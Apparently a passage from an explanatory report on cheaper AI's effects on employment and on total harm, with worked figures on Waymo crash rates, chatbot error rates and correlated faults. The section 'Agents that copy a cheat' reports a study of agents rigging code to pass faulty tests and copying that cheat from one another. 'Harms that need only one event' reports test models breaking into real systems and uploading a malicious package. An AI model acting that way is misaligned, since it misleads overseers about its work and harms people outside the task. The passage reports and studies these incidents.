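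A slowdown in hiring is consistent with automation. In Fofanah's simulation, when the elasticity of demand for each firm's product was 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs people lost. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

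The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The estimate also depends heavily on the trend line. The gap is 4.5 percent of the expected total, so other causes would account for all of it if they had slowed white-collar growth by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019.

BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* reports that Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, also blames an oversupply of college graduates for young people's difficulty finding office work. An oversupply can explain why more applicants compete for each job, but not why there are fewer jobs.

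Even if AI caused the entire gap, the number of missing jobs wouldn't show how much work it had taken over, because the same loss can result from a little automation when demand responds weakly to lower prices or a lot when it responds strongly. If white-collar work resembled the tax-return example, a 4.5 percent loss would mean that AI does about 6 percent of the hours at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 46 percent at an elasticity of 2. The source of the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere is also unclear. They could come from an aging population, ordinary growth, or money saved through AI.

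National unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, slightly lower than six years earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This rules out mass unemployment so far, but not a loss the size of the white-collar gap. Even if all 1.5 million people in that gap were looking for work, they would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate, and many have probably taken other jobs. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a Brookings Institution review, concludes that the evidence on current effects is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups.

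### Less time to adjust

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) include new jobs in their forecast in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey. They estimate that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to find a different kind of work. The forecast also includes economic trends other than AI, so the number of new jobs doesn't measure the demand created by cheaper AI.

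Many of these workers would find it hard to move into the growing occupations. Most of the decline in employment is in office support, retail and transportation, while much of the growth is in healthcare, construction and management. Only about one in seven workers could switch with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. An economy can therefore gain jobs overall while millions of people lose theirs and can't get the new ones.

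The timeline may be shorter than a decade. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

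Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

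Their forecasts have changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the original scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The new forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and employers would still need time, chips and often legal permission to use it.

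If the forecast were even partly correct, adjustment would be much harder. Moving 11 million workers over three years instead of ten raises the number who must move each year from 1.1 million to 3.7 million. In Fofanah's simulation, AI raised unemployment by 8.3 percentage points when it first arrived, and the increase shrank to 2.9 points midway through the run as firms expanded and dismissed workers found new jobs. If AI's abilities keep growing during that recovery, more people could lose their jobs before the first group has found work.

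## Does wider use of AI mean more harm?

Counting new demand usually makes a forecast of job losses smaller but a forecast of accidents and mistakes larger. When AI gets cheaper, risk exposure, meaning the expected harm from its use, changes by

D × (a − h) + N × a,

where D is the amount of diverted use, N is the amount of new use, a is the average harm each time AI does a task, and h is the average harm each time a person does it.

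Suppose translators make a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 contracts, and AI does so in 2 of every 100. A company gives AI the 100 contracts it used to send to translators, plus 200 that it used to leave untranslated. The first 100 now contain three fewer mistakes, but the other 200 contain four, so the total rises by one even though AI is more reliable than the translators. If N is the amount of new work, D is the amount of work AI takes over from people, and h and a are the rates of harm for people and AI, total harm falls only if N ÷ D is below h ÷ a − 1, which is 1.5 in this example. If AI is less reliable than people, harm rises even without any new use.

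The formula leaves out the harm of not doing a task. An untranslated contract, like a badly translated one, can lead to an expensive misunderstanding, and a tenant without a lawyer may lose a case they would have won with even mediocre AI advice. The formula works better for driving, because people who stay home rarely cause road injuries.

### Driverless miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, every million miles that Waymo takes over from human drivers prevents about 3.1 injury crashes, and every million miles that would not otherwise have been driven adds 0.67. The total number of injury crashes falls unless Waymo adds more than about 4.6 new miles for each mile it replaces.

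| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | New miles per replaced mile at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 4.6 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.9 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 5.2 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 6.9 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 9.0 |

Waymo sells the rides, so it has an interest in the result, and it also chose the comparison. But it relies on crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can check it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, found a similar result, with Waymo's injury crash rate 81 percent below that of human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

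The human figure is less certain than Waymo's. Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo assumes 32 percent of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, its advantage would be 74 percent and the threshold 2.8 new miles. The comparison group also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If a robotaxi replaces a sober Uber driver who crashes half as often as average, the threshold is 1.8. Waymo says no public data would allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

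Human-driven ride-hailing gives some idea of how many miles robotaxis might add. *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (2021), a study on the website of the transport consultancy Schaller Consulting, compared Uber and Lyft trips with how passengers would otherwise have traveled. The services increased driving on those trips by between 97 percent in Chicago and 157 percent in Boston, because drivers cruise without passengers and many riders would have walked or taken public transport. That is 1 to 1.6 new miles for each replaced mile. If robotaxis increased driving by as much and crashed at Waymo's average rate, injury crashes on these trips would fall by 54 to 65 percent.

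Whether robotaxis increase crashes can depend on which crashes are counted. IIHS found that Waymo had only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, so these crashes would increase there if robotaxis added more than about 0.5 new miles for each mile they replaced. Ride-hailing added about 1.2. If robotaxis added as many, they would cut injury crashes on the affected trips by 78 percent but increase police-reportable crashes by 42 percent.

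How much robotaxis could add to total driving before causing a net increase in crashes depends on how much human driving they replace. At Waymo's crash rates, the threshold is a 4.6 percent rise in total driving if robotaxis replace 1 percent of human driving, and about 460 percent if they replace all of it. Waymo's claim on its website that robotaxis would have to raise total driving by over 80 percent therefore doesn't follow from its own crash rates.

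Cheap fares are unlikely to bring enough new rides to cancel the safety benefit. At the Cairo elasticity of 0.7, cutting the price of every ride-hailing trip from $3.25 to $1 a mile would multiply rides by 2.3. If those rides had Waymo's crash rate instead of the average human driver's, they would still cause 59 percent fewer injury crashes than before. Injury crashes would rise only if the elasticity exceeded about 1.5.

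### Road deaths after Uber

Uber's cars have human drivers, so a ride is not automatically safer than the trip it replaces. But according to Hall, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found that ride-hailing reduced road deaths by 5.2 percent in the areas where it operated. They used Uber's records of monthly activity in each neighborhood. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) gives 5.4 percent and reports that the effect was mostly at night and on weekends. An earlier version, *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021), estimated that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1 percent and all American road deaths by 4 percent.

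In contrast, *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2022) found that road deaths rose after ride-hailing arrived in a city. Hall prefers the kind of data Anderson and Davis used, since an arrival date can't distinguish a city with a few Uber drivers from one with thousands. But the wider literature is inconclusive. Estimates in the 12 papers on road deaths that Cairncross and colleagues reviewed range from a 25.3 percent fall to a 3.3 percent rise. The median is a fall of 0.2 percent, and the weighted average, a fall of 5.4 percent, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

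Both results are possible because the effect depends on whom ride-hailing keeps from driving. Schaller Consulting reports that about 60 percent of riders in large, dense cities would otherwise have used public transport, walked, cycled or stayed home, while 40 percent would have taken their own car or a taxi. Suppose that 60 of every 100 ride-hailing miles are new driving and 40 replace other driving, and that a drunk driver is ten times as dangerous per mile as a sober one. If 8 of the 40 replaced miles would have been driven drunk, ride-hailing reduces danger by about 11 percent compared with the driving it replaces, but if only 4 would have been, it increases danger by about 32 percent.

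The same problem affects AI. An average human error rate is the wrong value for h if AI mostly replaces either the most careful people or the most careless.

### A small error rate times a billion users

If a billion people each ask AI one question a day and one answer in 10,000 causes real harm, that is 100,000 harmful answers a day. Some error rates are much higher. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including about one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the web.

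If 10 million voters each asked a chatbot one such question, a 14 percent error rate would produce 1.4 million bad answers. The change in harm depends on where they would otherwise have gotten their answers. If they would have used an official website that is wrong 1 percent of the time, AI adds 1.3 million bad answers. If they would have asked friends who are wrong 20 percent of the time, AI prevents 600,000. Many bad answers do no damage because the voter checks them or already has the right documents. The test did not measure how many people failed to vote because a chatbot was wrong.

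The more elastic demand is, the safer each use of AI has to be to keep total harm from rising. Suppose AI takes over an entire service at a tenth of the old price, and demand has constant elasticity.

| Elasticity | Use, as a multiple of its old level | Fall in harm per task needed to keep total harm level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 97% |
| 2 | 100 | 99% |

Waymo's 82 percent would be enough only in the first row. If an AI company got the elasticity of 2 it hoped for, use would grow a hundredfold, and its system would need one hundredth of the human error rate to keep total harm the same.

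These calculations treat every new task as equally dangerous, but many new uses of cheap AI have lower stakes than the work it replaces. A mistake in a chart for a team of six matters less than one in a company's accounts.

### Faults that copies share

Every copy of an AI model can have the same fault, whereas people make different mistakes at different times. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

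A fault that causes many failures at once can do more harm than the same number of separate failures. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If they stall independently, about one stalls each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If a shared fault stalls them all together, then on average none stalls on 999 days out of 1,000 and all of them stall on the remaining day. The average is still one stall a day, but if disruption grows with the square of the number of cars stalled that day, the shared fault causes about 500 times as much disruption over time.

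On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, though that number may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times.

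The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a support team large enough for an ordinary day fell behind, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

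Shared software also has an advantage, since a company can repair or stop every copy at once, though a repair may not work. Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6. The company then updated its software, but three more cars entered closed lanes within days (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Pausing freeway rides nationwide was more reliable than the update. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

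The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so the freeway incidents don't affect it. Waymo's crash data also include hardly any driving in snow. Each expansion to new roads, weather or cities makes the old crash rate a less reliable guide to future crashes.

Wider use can also increase the harm from each error, even if a chatbot's error rate stays the same, because new users may be less able to catch mistakes. Programmers who adopted AI early could often tell when its code was wrong. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may have no way to judge the answer, and may also have the least access to a doctor.

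Wider use can also make the rate of harm fall. According to *Rise of the machines*, the journal article on the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 percent less often. Many of Waymo's remaining crashes therefore involve human drivers hitting its cars from behind. If robotaxis replaced those drivers, Waymo's crash rate would probably fall.

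### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents that work together can learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or break the rules by writing code rigged to pass. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

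The cheat spread even after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

Team size alone didn't cause the cheating. When agents in teams of 256 had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 cheated. But a larger team is more likely to include a first cheater. Suppose 1 percent of agents cheat unprompted and, in the worst case, everyone else on the team copies them. A team of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including a first cheater and averages 0.96 cheaters. A team of 100 has a 63 percent chance and averages 63 cheaters, about 66 times as many for ten times the agents.

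Real teams may be much safer than that. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also faded in the networks, where none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The experiments are good evidence that harm per agent can depend on how agents are connected, but they can't show how often it will in ordinary use.

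### When checking falls behind

People who check AI's work can keep harm down until there is too much to check. Suppose reviewers can read 800 documents a month and catch every error in them, and AI makes an error in 5 percent of documents. If AI writes 1,000 documents a month, 200 go unread and 10 errors get through. Doubling its output to 2,000 leaves 1,200 unread and lets 60 errors through, which is six times the harm.

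If monitoring doesn't grow with use, the recorded rate of harm may look stable or even fall while the true rate rises. At the software company that doubled its developers' output, people reviewed a smaller share of the code. *Rise of the machines* relied on people to read and classify crash reports, and it says this method is unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that the federal system for monitoring these vehicles needs improvement.

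### Harms that need only one event

Some harms don't depend on how many customers use AI. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests of their own models.

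These incidents depended on what the models could do, how many tests the companies ran and how well they isolated those tests, not on customers buying anything. Halving sales of existing models wouldn't have prevented the incidents, and neither would a lower error rate in customer service.

Customers can cause other one-off harms, such as when a single user gets help with a dangerous weapon. If each use has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, that chance is about 10 percent after 100,000 uses, 63 percent after a million and 99.995 percent after 10 million. The chance grows almost in proportion to use at first, but once it is close to 100 percent, even halving use barely reduces it, so safety depends on making p much smaller or keeping the dangerous ability out of the model.

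### Faster development and earlier warnings

AI sales can indirectly affect one-off risks by funding more powerful models. Developers can buy chips with revenue from either replaced or new work, but new demand makes total revenue larger.

The elasticity of demand affects accidents and the development of dangerous abilities differently. If the elasticity is 0.5, a price cut increases use, and with it the number of ordinary mistakes, but it lowers revenue and may slow development. If the elasticity is 2, both use and revenue rise. But development depends only loosely on revenue. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was spending more on computing than it earned, so investors can pay for dangerous abilities long before customers do.

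Wide use can also reduce later harm by exposing faults early. For a fault that appears once in a million rides, a company needs about 3 million rides to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. That takes more than a year at 50,000 rides a week but only six weeks at 500,000. The larger service finds the fault sooner, but after about the same number of incidents. If the repair then takes a month, the larger service will have about two more incidents on average during that time, and the smaller one 0.2. Slow repairs therefore remove much of the benefit of finding faults early.

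Revenue can pay for repairs, testing and support staff, but competition can push companies to spend it on the next model instead. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. That argument is strong for crashes, because each one does limited damage and the lessons from it improve every car, but it is much weaker for a failure that does irreversible damage the first time.
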